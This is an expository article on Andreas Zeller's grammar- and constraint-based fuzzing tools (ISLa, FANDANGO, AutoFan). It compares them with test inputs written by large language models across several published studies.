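# Andreas Zeller on using large language models for test generation and fuzzing

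## Generating test inputs from grammars and constraints

Andreas Zeller is a software engineering researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and a professor at Saarland University in Germany. He is best known for his work on automated debugging and on generating test inputs from formal descriptions of a program's input language. He and his co-authors want large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained to predict text and can write code on request, to help write those descriptions, while a conventional generator produces the tests. The abstract of Zeller's talk *Language-Based Software Testing* describes testers drawing on "their own knowledge and LLM knowledge".

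### Random bytes and the parser

Fuzzing means testing a program automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's response to a test is correct. The simplest oracle checks whether the program crashes, since a crash means something is wrong. To see how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program, testers measure code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests execute.

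Most programs start by parsing their input and reject whatever does not parse, so only valid inputs reach the code behind the parser. Popular fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer try to reach that code by changing sample inputs at random and building on the changes that reach new code. This is fast, but Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* that it depends heavily on good samples and often struggles with structured formats. Zeller (2024) calls the result a "coverage glass ceiling" in *Advances in Language-Based Testing*. Coverage climbs for a while and then flattens out, because random changes do not assemble complex structures.

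Zeller (2023), in *How to Create the Nastiest Test Inputs Ever*, illustrates the problem with a very small format as his running example, the optional heartbeat message in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A client checks that a server is still alive by sending it some bytes, which the server must send back unchanged. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, define four fields for the message: a one-byte type (1 for a request, 2 for a response), a two-byte payload length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

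Random bytes get the type right once in 256 tries, as Zeller (2023) says in the spoken version of the talk. The length field is much harder because it has 16 bits, and only one of its 65,536 possible values equals the length of a given payload. Getting both fields right takes 256 × 65,536 tries on average, or about 16.8 million. A real server accepts a few more values, since only the length field marks where the payload stops and the padding starts. If a message carries five bytes of payload and sixteen of padding, any length from 0 to 5 leaves enough padding, so six of the 65,536 values pass. Random bytes are far less likely to form an interesting C program than a valid heartbeat, which has only four fields.

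### A grammar, and what it leaves out

An input grammar is a set of rules that defines the syntax of a program's inputs. For the heartbeat request, slightly simplified from Zeller's slides, it looks like this:

```
<request> ::= 0x01 <length> <payload> <padding>
<length>  ::= <byte> <byte>
<payload> ::= <byte>*
<padding> ::= <byte>*
```

Names in angle brackets stand for parts that other rules define, and the star means "any number of". A program can use the rules to split a message into its fields or to produce new messages. To produce one, it starts with `<request>` and replaces each name with the right-hand side of its rule, choosing at random wherever there is a choice, until only bytes remain. Crump and colleagues cite fuzzers that compile a grammar into code and emit millions of inputs per second. By Zeller's count, LangFuzz, a grammar-based fuzzer from 2012, found more than 2,600 bugs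 in JavaScript.

The grammar settles the type byte for good. It does nothing for the length field, because its rules expand `<length>` and `<payload>` independently of each other, and the odds for that field remain one in 65,536. The missing piece is a constraint, a condition on parts of an input that a grammar alone cannot express:

```
uint16(<length>) = len(<payload>)
```

Here `uint16` reads two bytes as a number. A grammar and its constraints together form a specification. Nearly every complex format needs such constraints. In XML, a closing tag must repeat the name of its opening tag. Programming languages require variables to be declared before they are used, and many binary formats carry checksums. Even the heartbeat needs a second constraint, `len(<padding>) >= 16`, which the standard requires but Zeller's slides omit.

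Once a tester has written the constraint, they can negate it by adding `not`. `not (uint16(<length>) = len(<payload>))` describes requests that are correct everywhere except in the length field, which testers also want. The standard requires a server to silently discard any message whose stated length is too large. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, failed to check this, which caused the Heartbleed bug of 2014. An attacker could announce a long payload, send a short one, and receive part of the server's memory in the reply. Plain negation also allows lengths that are too small, which a server will accept, so a tester looking for this bug would keep the padding at sixteen bytes and replace `=` with `>`. Nearly all malformed messages made from random bytes fail at the first byte and never reach the length check.

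Zeller's talk goes on to "nasty" inputs of other kinds. One added constraint puts a database command that deletes a customer table into the payload. Another asks for a payload of at least 100 million bytes, in the hope of overflowing a buffer. (Taken literally, that one contradicts the length constraint, since a 16-bit field cannot count past 65,535. The tester would have to drop one of the two to get any message at all.)

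### ISLa: solving the constraints symbolically

Finding inputs that satisfy a constraint is harder than writing the constraint. *Input Invariants* (Steinhöfel and Zeller, 2022) presents ISLa, the first of the two CISPA generators. ISLa relies on Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying logical formulas over data such as numbers and strings. For the heartbeat, ISLa works as follows.

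1. ISLa starts with a tree that has a single node, `<request>`, and attaches the constraint to it.
2. It expands the tree by the grammar's rules until the fields that the constraint mentions appear: `0x01 <length> <payload> <padding>`.
3. The constraint now concerns two particular nodes in the tree. ISLa passes the formula to Z3, along with a regular expression that approximates the grammar's rule for each field. Without it, Z3 might return a string that satisfies the formula and breaks the syntax, such as three spaces where the grammar wants a three-letter name.
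4. Z3 returns a solution, say `0x0005` and `hello`. ISLa parses these values into subtrees, puts them in place and removes the solved formula from its list.
5. Nothing constrains the padding further, so an ordinary grammar fuzzer fills it in.

ISLa keeps many half-expanded trees in a queue and picks the next one with a heuristic that favours trees that need little work to finish and that use parts of the grammar not yet seen. Some constraints require an element to exist somewhere in the tree, such as a declaration for a name already in use. If it is missing, ISLa looks for a place to insert one, then rechecks the constraints it had already solved. Checksums are more or less impossible to express in the solver's language, so Steinhöfel and Zeller wrote a separate 15-line routine for the one in TAR, an archive format.

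They evaluated ISLa on five formats: TAR, XML, CSV tables, the markup language reStructuredText (reST), and Scriptsize-C, a small subset of C. For each, they compared the bare grammar with the grammar plus constraints, averaging results over two one-hour runs, and used a real program such as the clang compiler or the `tar` tool to check which inputs were valid. They also measured grammar coverage, the share of a grammar's rules, or of combinations of rules, that a set of inputs uses. They used k-path coverage, which Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller (2022) define in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*. With k = 1, full coverage requires the inputs to use every symbol of the grammar; with k = 2, every symbol beneath each of its possible parents; and so on to greater depths. Havrikov and colleagues found that the measure can help predict code coverage. The ISLa coverage figures combine k = 3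 and k = 4 and count only valid inputs.

| Format | Lines of constraints | Valid share, grammar alone → with constraints | Valid inputs per minute | Grammar coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scriptsize-C | 10 | 24% → 100% | 113 → 387 | 53% → 58% |
| XML | 18 | 17% → 100% | 140 → 126 | 66% → 91% |
| TAR | 61 | 0% → 100% | 0 → 19 | 0% → 87% |
| reST | 24 | 34% → 100% | 88 → 404 | 100% → 100% |
| CSV | 4 | 61% → 100% | 490 → 127 | 100% → 100% |

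With a modest number of lines of constraints, all generated inputs were valid in every format. The effect on the speed of producing valid inputs was mixed. It fell for XML and CSV, but the inputs themselves improved. With the grammar alone, almost all valid XML documents were single self-closing tags, and only 0.03% of the documents that contained an opening tag were valid. The most common valid C program was a lone semicolon. Adding constraints increased the average length of a CSV file from 9 characters to 1,103.

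ISLa's rate of nineteen TAR files a minute is very slow by the standards of fuzzing. Zeller told his 2023 audience that a complex set of constraints might take a minute or longer to solve, and that some could not be solved at all. In his 2024 slides, he described ISLa as "powerful, but slow and inflexible".

### FANDANGO: evolving inputs until they fit

In June 2025 José Antonio Zamudio Amaya, Marius Smytzek and Zeller presented FANDANGO at ISSTA, a conference on software testing. FANDANGO keeps the grammar and replaces the solver with a genetic algorithm, a search method that produces better candidates from existing ones. In his 2024 slides, Zeller works through an example with a grammar for arithmetic expressions and two constraints, that the expression must have a value of at least 100 and that it must be exactly ten characters long.

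FANDANGO first generates a population of random expressions from the grammar, such as `2 + 2`, `-20` and `79 + 7 * -3`. It scores each one against the constraints and keeps the best. It then recombines them, for example by taking one piece each from `811 * (-23 + 4)` and a longer expression containing `34798 / 79` to form `(-23 + 4) * (34798 / 79)`. It also mutates them, for example by replacing the number `9023` inside an expression with a newly generated `(-79 - 529)`. Both operations work on the parts that the grammar defines, so the results are always syntactically correct. FANDANGO repeats the scoring, selection, recombination and mutation until a candidate meets every constraint. In Zeller's example, that candidate is `79 + 7 * 3`, which has ten characters and a value of exactly 100. The first population already included the similar `79 + 7 * -3`, which is one character too long and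 has a value of 58.

For the heartbeat, the population would consist of requests with random lengths and payloads. Whether evolution makes progress depends on how the requests are scored. If the score reflects the distance between the stated and the true length, a request that is off by two scores better than one that is off by thousands, so the search can improve gradually. A cryptographic hash prevents this gradual improvement, because a near miss scores no better than any other wrong value. Zeller's list of ongoing work includes a symbolic solver for "chaotic search spaces", presumably for cases like this.

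Dropping Z3 also meant that constraints no longer had to be written in the solver's language. FANDANGO accepts any Python expression, including library calls, so a tester can request a thousand inputs in which a voltage field follows a Gaussian distribution and never exceeds 20 millivolts. An audience member in 2023 had asked why people could not write their constraints in Python. Zeller answered that a generator written in Python can only produce inputs, whereas a language specification can also be used to parse, check and mutate them. FANDANGO combines the two approaches, using Python for the constraints and a grammar for everything else.

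Zeller sees control as the main benefit. In Michely's (2025) press release *Survival of the fuzziest*, he argues that testers know what a typical input looks like and tend to have an idea where the bugs are. In his example, a tester might wonder how the software of a custom furniture shop handles a seat of one square kilometre, and FANDANGO would compute dimensions that give that area.

### How the two generators compare

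The ISSTA paper reports that FANDANGO is ten to a thousand times faster than ISLa "without sacrificing precision". The reproduction instructions in FANDANGO's documentation describe an experiment that runs for one hour on each of the five formats from the ISLa study, then computes grammar coverage. *Search-Based Generation of Complex Inputs with FANDANGO* (Zamudio Amaya, Smytzek and Zeller, 2026), a later summary, reports 100% validity and grammar coverage equal to or higher than ISLa's. *Constraint-Driven Fuzzing at Scale with FANDANGO* (2026), a paper on the tool's public release, instead reports "near-perfect validity", so the 100% figure may be slightly overstated.

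The speedup is large enough that details of the set-up are unlikely to explain it, even though Zeller's group built both tools and chose the formats. The coverage result is weaker. On CSV and reST, the grammar alone had already scored 100% in the ISLa study, with CSV files averaging nine characters, so a tie on those two formats is almost no evidence of how rich the inputs are.

Crump and colleagues, Zeller among them, gave FANDANGO the CSV grammar and the constraint that all rows have the same number of fields, and it produced only files with one row or one column. These files are valid but useless for most purposes. When they required three rows and three columns, FANDANGO needed more than ten seconds to generate a single file, and with more or harder constraints the time grew to minutes or hours.

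Their remedy, FANDANGO-RS, translates the grammar into Rust, a fast compiled language, and uses better search algorithms. Together, these changes make generation another three to four orders of magnitude faster. FANDANGO-RS can also treat each constraint as a separate goal, keeping every candidate unless another is at least as good on all goals and better on at least one. A single total score would instead rank candidates with different strengths on one scale. On a subset of C, the version with separate goals generated 877 diverse valid programs per minute, while the original FANDANGO and FANDANGO-RS with a single combined score generated none.

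### Who writes the specification?

All these numbers apply only once somebody has written the grammar and the constraints. *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* gives an idea of how much work that can take.

 

The 2024 paper describes a trial of ISLa on 25 operations from one dialect of MLIR, a framework for building compilers. Writing the specification required an in-depth understanding of both the dialect and ISLa's language, and a graduate student then spent several more days debugging the constraints. With the constraints enabled, ISLa still generated only one operation, which does nothing, and the team had to disable them to get the other 24. The team was proposing a rival tool and had some reason to emphasize these problems, but days of expert work is still a lot for 25 operations.

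The heartbeat is an easy case, with four fields defined in a published standard. Zeller's 2024 slides describe a harder one, the German standard for electronic invoices. It has 180 data fields and rules in legalistic prose about which amounts must add up to which. Its official test suite consists of 60 manually written invoices, none of which contains an uncommon value.

Most programs have no written specification of their input language, which is recorded only in a parser's source code, scattered documentation and sample files. Zeller's group has worked for years on mining grammars from code and constraints from samples. An LLM can also use the prose documentation, and it can write both grammars and Python.

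## Test inputs written by a language model compared with inputs from a specification

An LLM that can write a grammar for a file format can also write the files. Bettscheider and Zeller (2025), in *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing*, give the most direct argument for generating the files from a specification instead. They argue that test inputs should be both valid and uncommon, so that they test corner cases that everyday inputs never reach. Random bytes are rarely valid, while samples from public sources, collected "say, via an LLM", tend to be common. A grammar can meet both requirements because everything it produces is valid and its rules include rare features as well as popular ones.

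The premise about LLMs is plausible, since a model trained to predict text will by default write the kind of JSON file it has seen most often. But Bettscheider and Zeller assert this in their introduction and run no LLM in the paper. The abstract of *Generating Test Inputs and Interactions with the Fandango Fuzzer* (2026), a conference tutorial, adds, also without measurements, that LLM-based systems can generate small examples but do not explore the space of inputs systematically. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) makes a similar argument about choosing between candidate programs, where LLM-written inputs may miss subtle differences in behaviour that coverage-guided fuzzing would find.

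A grammar contains the rare features, but a generator may not pick them, as FANDANGO's valid one-column CSV files show.

### A grammar from the parser's own code

Most of Bettscheider and Zeller's paper is about getting a grammar when nobody has written one. Earlier tools learn grammars from sample inputs, so the grammars miss syntax that the samples lack. If no JSON sample contains the value `NaN`, for example, the grammar will not contain it either. Their tool, STALAGMITE, works in four steps and needs only the source code of a recursive-descent parser, a common design in which each element of the syntax has its own function.

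1. STALAGMITE executes the parser symbolically. It leaves the input characters open, follows both sides of each branch, and records what the input must look like to get there. Loops and recursive calls would make the number of paths explode, so it abandons any path that goes beyond about four rounds of an input-reading loop or a recursion depth of three.
2. For every path on which the parser accepts the input, it notes which function and which loop iteration consumed each character, and which other characters would have worked in that place.
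3. These notes form parse trees, which STALAGMITE merges into a grammar. Functions become the grammar's symbols, and the loops and recursion become unbounded again. If the parser accepted many different strings as one kind of token, the tool picks the narrowest predefined class that fits them all, such as digits.
4. The result often allows too much. STALAGMITE therefore generates inputs from the grammar, runs the parser on them, and repairs the rejected ones piece by piece. For a small C-like language called TINY-C, the parser rejects `5 = 1;` but accepts `a = 1;`, so the tool narrows the rule for the left side of an assignment. It keeps such a change only if a set of known valid inputs still parses.

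Bettscheider and Zeller measured the precision and recall of mined grammars for nine parsers. Precision is the share of 1,000 inputs from the mined grammar that the parser accepts. Recall is the share of 1,000 valid inputs from a reference grammar that the mined grammar can parse. Both exceeded 99% for seven parsers. Much of this result came from the repair step, which raised precision on TINY-C from 15.7% to 99.6%.

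The two weaker results came from MJS, a parser for a subset of JavaScript with over 16,000 lines of code, and PARSON, a JSON parser. On MJS, precision was 65.0%, and the repair step wrongly narrowed a rule, which cut recall from 100% to 84.4%. PARSON reached 87.1% precision and 81.2% recall because it reads part of its input backwards, which STALAGMITE cannot handle. Run times ranged from under a minute to about 25 hours, and four of the nine parsers used up the 24 hours allowed for the main analysis.

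One uncommon input is `{true: infinity,}`, which violates the JSON standard in three ways, since keys must be strings, infinity is not a legal value, and a comma may not come last. HARRYDC-JSON, one of the tested parsers, accepts it. Anyone reading the mined grammar can see that this parser takes any value as a key, but could not learn this from a collection of ordinary JSON files. MJS also accepts `let a b` without the comma that JavaScript requires.

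This example supports a narrower claim than the general argument for specifications, because the odd input `{true: infinity,}` comes from analysing the code. A grammar written from the JSON standard, by a person or an LLM, would not produce it either. An LLM with the same code in its prompt might find it too, but Bettscheider and Zeller did not try that. Their method also finds no constraints, and they say it cannot handle binary formats with length fields or checksums, which rules out even the four-field heartbeat message.

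### Valid C programs, and very small ones

Crump and colleagues used FANDANGO-RS, the fast Rust version of FANDANGO, to generate C programs, which they checked with the gcc compiler. Their grammar covers a subset of C without conditional statements, arrays or pointers. Their constraints require, among other things, that programs declare variables before use and not twice in the same scope, that they access only fields that exist, that functions return a value where they should, and that all types match. Each run lasted about a minute, including the time for gcc's checks. The figures for FANDANGO-RS with constraints are for the version that treats each constraint as a separate goal.

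| Generator and specification | Valid programs / all programs | Grammar coverage (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| FANDANGO-RS, grammar alone | 656 / 5,600 | 72.6% |
| FANDANGO-RS, validity constraints | 2,142 / 2,143 | 69.4% |
| FANDANGO-RS, validity and size constraints | 877 / 939 | 68.9% |
| FANDANGO, grammar alone | 1,493 / 3,100 | 66.3% |
| FANDANGO, validity constraints | 540 / 540 | 51.7% |

The constraints tripled the number of valid programs from FANDANGO-RS, but those programs covered slightly less of the grammar. They also had a couple of statements at most, because a very short program trivially satisfies most constraints. Crump and colleagues then required at least five statements and at most one function definition and one struct definition, which produced the 877 larger programs. So evolutionary search has the same tendency towards small examples that the FANDANGO tutorial attributes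 to LLMs. The tester can correct this by adding a few constraints, but the search becomes slower. The study measured only grammar coverage, so it is unknown how much of gcc's own code the programs exercised.

Crump and colleagues also spent a minute comparing gcc with CCC, a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They included programs that break a few constraints and found two faults. CCC lets a program declare the same variable twice in one scope, and it accepts non-constant starting values for global variables. Two hand-built generators, Csmith and YARPGen, had found other bugs in CCC, but not these two. Crump and colleagues call Csmith a much more complete tool for testing C compilers than theirs. They think the advantage of a grammar and constraints lies in new languages, where LLMs have little code to learn from, but they did not test this.

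### Validity

The broadest early test of LLM-written inputs, from 2023, is *Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024). It used GPT-4 to condense a system's documentation into a prompt, from which StarCoder, a smaller model, wrote test programs. It compared this approach with conventional fuzzers over 24 hours, averaging five runs. Each cell below gives the conventional tool's result first and Fuzz4All's second.

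| Target | Conventional fuzzer | Programs | Valid share | Lines of code covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (C) | GrayC | 104,326 → 44,324 | 96% → 37% | 167,453 → 198,927 |
| G++ (C++) | YARPGen | 255,581 → 26,365 | 99.99% → 41% | 166,614 → 210,743 |
| CVC5 (logic solver) | TypeFuzz | 43,001 → 36,054 | 93% → 48% | 46,174 → 57,674 |
| Go | go-fuzz | 20,002 → 22,817 | 100% → 23% | 38,024 → 43,317 |
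| javac (Java) | Hephaestus | 728,217 → 31,967 | 57% → 49% | 10,285 → 16,552 |
| Qiskit (quantum programs) | MorphQ | 38,474 → 33,454 | 100% → 25% | 19,929 → 34,988 |

Most of the LLM's programs were invalid, and together they reached more code than the conventional fuzzers did on every target, so these results are almost the opposite of "valid but common".

Grammar-constrained decoding is now a simple way to ensure valid syntax. It blocks every next token (a word or piece of a word) that cannot lead to a text the grammar allows, so each finished output is syntactically valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Without the blocking, only 2 of 500 test files for the SQLite database matched the paper's grammar. That figure understates the model's ability, because the grammar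 required a particular timeout setting that the prompt never mentioned.

Constraints are harder for a language model to satisfy. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, used GPT-4o to write tests for code changes in eight programs, mostly parsers and interpreters. It did well on XML and JavaScript but badly on PDF. One PDF file had nearly all the elements needed to expose a bug but lacked `QuadPoints` and `Rect`, two properties that the program requires in every annotation of that type. The program stopped processing the file before reaching the changed code. When Liu and colleagues added the properties by hand, the program no longer stopped early. A FANDANGO specification could state that requirement once, and every generated file would then meet it.

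### Coverage

Xia and colleagues report 36.8% more coverage on average than the best conventional fuzzer for each target. Part of this gain may come from the limits of conventional generators rather than from how common the inputs are. These generators often leave out parts of a language to keep their programs valid. Invalid programs also exercise a compiler's error handling, which a fuzzer with 99.99% valid output barely tests. None of the conventional tools combines a general-purpose grammar with user-written constraints as FANDANGO does.

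Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues come closer to isolating what the LLM contributes. They compared an LLM that writes inputs under a grammar with a baseline, Grammarinator, which expands a grammar at random without an LLM. Each method supplied 100 seeds (starting inputs) for the mutation-based fuzzer AFL++, which then ran for an hour.

Their main interest was a flaw in grammar-constrained decoding. If the model puts nearly all its probability on a forbidden token, the blocking shifts that probability to whatever is left, even if it leads to a text the model considers very unlikely. The outputs are valid but no longer follow the model's own preferences among valid texts. To correct this, the method takes a valid text *w*, cuts it at some point, and has the model rewrite the rest under the grammar, giving *w′*. It replaces *w* with *w′* with probability

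min(1, [P(*w′*) · q(*w* | *w′*)] / [P(*w*) · q(*w′* | *w*)]),

where P is the probability the model gives a text and q(*w′* | *w*) is the chance of arriving at *w′* from *w*. Repeating this step brings the outputs closer to the model's own distribution over valid texts.

| Source of the 100 seeds | Branches covered, SQLite | Branches covered, libxml2 (XML) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarinator, no LLM | 25.0% | 8.5% |
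| LLM, grammar-constrained decoding | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| LLM, best variant with ten correction steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

The LLM's choices within a grammar thus made better seeds than random choices did. This result counts against the view that an LLM's typical inputs are a handicap, but the evidence is limited. AFL++ mutated the seeds for an hour, so the coverage reflects both the seeds and the mutations, and a common input may be a good place to start mutating. The experiment covers one small model and two programs, with one prompt for each program. Grammarinator had no constraints to shape its output. Every method got 100 seeds, although a random generator could have produced far more in the time the LLM needed.

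Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, reached the same goal with a different method. It discards the model's invalid texts, records every beginning that cannot lead to a valid text, and excludes those beginnings from later attempts. On XML, its seeds led to about 7,985 covered lines, against 7,115 for plain grammar-constrained decoding. The earlier correction method reached 7,965, so the new method's advantage over it is mainly that it needs fewer attempts. It needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid XML files, while the correction method, at ten steps per file, takes about a thousand. The new method fails when the model rarely satisfies the grammar and its errors share no common beginning. In one SQL experiment with two of the models, 2,000 attempts did not yield 100 valid files.

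### Variety

Asking a model the same question repeatedly produces many similar answers. Fuzz4All counters this by changing the prompt each round. It adds a valid program from an earlier round and asks the model to mutate it, write an equivalent one, or write something new. After 24 hours, its coverage was still rising, while that of the conventional fuzzers had levelled off. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that LLM-based systems fail to explore, though a system that reuses a single prompt may well do so.

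There is stronger evidence for the tension Bettscheider and Zeller describe between valid and uncommon inputs. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) describes experiments in which LLMs mutate inputs inside a fuzzer. Higher coverage correlated with more varied mutations and, up to a threshold, with syntactic correctness. Prompt engineering could make the output more correct but less varied. These are correlations, but they suggest that relying on the prompt alone to make inputs valid can reduce their variety. A grammar enforces the syntax separately, so the prompt can be used to request unusual inputs.

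### Getting close to a bug

Liu and colleagues generated tests for specific code changes rather than for broad coverage. Their tool, Cleverest, gives the LLM the developer's description of a code change, the change itself and the name of the input format. The LLM gets up to five attempts, with feedback after each one on whether the test reached the changed code and whether the program's output differed. The study used 36 known memory bugs, each with the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. With GPT-4o, Cleverest found 7 of the bugs from the changes that introduced them and reproduced 13 from the fixes.

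Liu and colleagues compared Cleverest with WAFLGo, a fuzzer that steers its mutations towards changed code. Across both tasks, Cleverest found about as many bugs in under two minutes as WAFLGo did in 24 hours. WAFLGo had better seeds, most of which already reached the changed code, while Cleverest had the developer's description of the change, which mattered a great deal. On the logic solver Z3, where the messages for the fixes contained only "fix" and an issue number, Cleverest reproduced no bugs. Deleting the word "eval-ed" from the message for one JavaScript bug made the tests miss it. Much of the tool's success therefore comes from turning a sentence about a change into a matching input. This gives testers, through plain English, the kind of control that Zeller wants them to have through constraints.

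On the 26 bug-introducing changes where both tools could run, WAFLGo found 10 bugs and Cleverest 7. When Liu and colleagues used the LLM's tests as seeds for a conventional fuzzer, the total rose to 20. The LLM's tests often came close to triggering a bug but missed it, and mutating them, which takes little compute, was enough to trigger it. In one case the LLM wrote a regular expression with the right escape sequence, but the bug also needed a very long string after it, which the fuzzer supplied. The improvement from adding the fuzzer is the best measured support for the tutorial's claim about exploration.

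### Cost per input, and newer models

Fuzz4All produced about 31 C programs a minute on one graphics card, about 11 of them valid. FANDANGO-RS produced 877 valid programs a minute, but in a far simpler subset of C. Cleverest generates at most five inputs per run, and Liu and colleagues report model fees of about $0.20 for formats such as XML and JavaScript and $0.50 for harder ones such as PDF.

These figures leave out the effort of writing the specification. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of the field, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) treat a reusable generator and a finished test as different products, and point out that the choice between them changes the denominator in an evaluation. A specification that takes an expert several days isn't worth the effort for five tests, but is well worth it for a million. They also warn against comparing coverage between tools that had access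 to different information, such as Cleverest and WAFLGo.

Most of the models in these experiments are old, and results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this matters. With DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from January 2025, Cleverest found 10 newly introduced bugs instead of 7 and reproduced 20 instead of 13. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, its tests reached the changed code less often.

Better models can also make the tools around them unnecessary. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) ran four specialised tools for writing Java unit tests, most of them built around GPT-3.5, with three models from 2024. They compared the tools with a plain prompt followed by up to five rounds of repair. Tests from the plain prompt covered 50.0% of lines, against 42.4% for the best of the four tools, and detected 33.8%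 of artificially planted faults, against 28.4%. About 20% of the generated tests still did not compile, and almost 43% did not pass.

The study applies only indirectly to Zeller's approach, because it did not include a grammar-based fuzzer and because unit tests call a program's functions directly, without needing a file format. The four tools compensate for weaknesses of a particular generation of models, so they lose their value as those weaknesses disappear. A generator that checks every input against a specification gives the same guarantee whichever model helped to write it. Better models make that guarantee less valuable only to the extent that they produce valid inputs without it.

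## Language models that write the specification

AutoFan is the main attempt by Zeller and his co-authors to have an LLM write the specification from prose documentation. *Synthesizing Precise Protocol Specs from Natural Language for Effective Test Generation* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents it under its original name, AutoSpec. The 2026 conference version uses the name AutoFan and has the same main results. Kuangxiangzi Liu and Dhiman Chakraborty work at Volkswagen, and their co-authors Alexander Liggesmeyer and Zeller are at CISPA.

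Volkswagen writes its testing requirements in natural language, and engineers turn them into tests by hand. When the team asked LLMs to write the tests directly, it got invented inputs, missed corner cases and tests it could not trace to a requirement, though it gives no figures for these problems. Volkswagen's specifications are confidential, so AutoFan works on public internet protocols.

### Interaction grammars as oracles

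A network protocol is a conversation, so its specification has to cover who sends what, and when. Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller (2026), in *Language-Based Protocol Testing*, introduce interaction grammars, in which every message carries the name of the party that sends it. The start of a session in SMTP, the protocol for sending email, looks roughly like this:

```
<greeting> ::= <client:helo> (<server:welcome> | <server:error>)
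<helo>     ::= 'HELO ' <hostname> '\r\n'
<welcome>  ::= '250 Hello ' <hostname> '\r\n'
```

The client gives a host name, and the server either repeats it in a greeting or reports an error. A constraint requires the two names to match:

```
<client:helo>.<hostname> = <server:welcome>.<hostname>
```

FANDANGO can play either party. When it plays the client, a session runs as follows.

1. FANDANGO works out from the grammar which messages may come next, and from whom.
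2. If it is the client's turn, it generates a message that satisfies the constraints and sends it.
3. When a reply arrives, it parses the reply against everything the server may send at that point. A reply that fits nothing is a protocol violation.
4. It adds a reply that does fit to the tree of the whole session and checks the constraints, including those that refer to earlier messages. It also locks the reply, because the evolutionary search could otherwise satisfy a constraint by rewriting what the server had sent.

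The specification therefore serves as an oracle as well as a generator. Parsing also lets FANDANGO react to replies. For example, an FTP server sends the number of the port it will use to transfer a file, and FANDANGO reads the number and connects to that port.

Liggesmeyer and his co-authors wrote specifications for SMTP, FTP, DNS (which translates domain names into addresses), a web service for film quotes, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each specification took at most 79 grammar rules, seven constraints and 149 lines of Python. On FTP, FANDANGO reached full grammar coverage at k = 5 in about eight minutes when it steered towards unused parts of the grammar, and in three hours when it chose messages at random. On DNS, coverage stopped at about 82% because the server never sends some replies that the grammar allows. Testing DNS was also slow, at 0.3 messages per second, mainly because FANDANGO parses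 binary replies bit by bit.

They then compared FANDANGO with AFLNet, a fuzzer that mutates recorded sessions, on the LightFTP server. FANDANGO covered 80.3% of the server's statements in 13.5 minutes, while AFLNet covered 69.6% in 24 hours. The gap in branch coverage was much smaller, 52.4% against 49.7%. AFLNet reached more of the error handling, which FANDANGO's valid messages rarely trigger. The comparison covers only one server and one other fuzzer, and the 13.5 minutes exclude the time spent writing the grammar.

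FANDANGO also found a bug in LightFTP that doesn't cause a crash. The FTP command `PROT C` tells the server to stop encrypting the data channel. LightFTP confirmed the change but kept encrypting. AFLNet detects only crashes and hangs, so it cannot detect this bug.

### From a standard to a grammar

AutoFan starts from an RFC, the type of document that defines internet standards, and produces an interaction grammar in six steps.

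1. AutoFan splits the RFC into sections, and the LLM picks out those that contain rules. AutoFan records the section and paragraph behind each result.
2. For each of these sections, the LLM fills in a form with the protocol's states, commands, transitions, syntax and constraints. A conventional program rejects forms with missing or impossible entries, and the LLM gets one more try.
3. The LLM turns each form into a small graph. Fixed rules discard anything without a source paragraph, prefer binding text to examples, merge the graphs and flag contradictions.
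4. AutoFan computes the shortest valid route to each command. In POP3, a protocol for fetching email, a client must log in with `USER` and `PASS` before it can delete a message.
5. The LLM writes the grammar along these routes, using the RFC passages that belong to each, and attaches constraints.
6. FANDANGO runs the grammar against a real server. Another LLM agent reads the errors and the recorded sessions, finds the rule at fault and proposes the smallest change that would fix it. This repeats up to seven times.

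Most syntax errors in the grammars disappeared within two or three rounds of repair. Sessions in which the server behaved differently from the grammar were harder to fix.

### What AutoFan recovered

The evaluation used a GPT-4-class model, several generations behind current ones. One of the authors wrote a reference grammar for each protocol by hand, and the team compared AutoFan's grammars with these. IMAP is another protocol for fetching email, and ManageSieve manages mail filters. The last two columns show how many of the client's commands a real server accepted.

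| Protocol | Expert's writing time | Client message types found | Server message types found | Constraints found | Accepted, AutoFan | Accepted, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP3 | 3.5 h | 14 of 14 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| SMTP | 9.5 h | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| IMAP | 14 h | 25 of 30 | 12 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| FTP | 5.5 h | 25 of 31 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 8 | 25 of 31 | 28 of 31 |
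| ManageSieve | 5 h | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 10 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

On average, AutoFan found 92.8% of client message types and 80.2% of server message types, and the servers accepted 81.5% of commands. Of the 100 client commands across the five protocols, the servers accepted 83 from AutoFan and 90 from the expert. Of AutoFan's 17 failures, seven came from errors in its grammars, seven were commands that the server does not implement, two needed an encrypted connection, and one depended on data stored on the server. Complete sessions succeeded less often, from 57% for SMTP to 90% for POP3. The IMAP figures are odd, since 27 accepted commands is more than the 25 types that AutoFan found.

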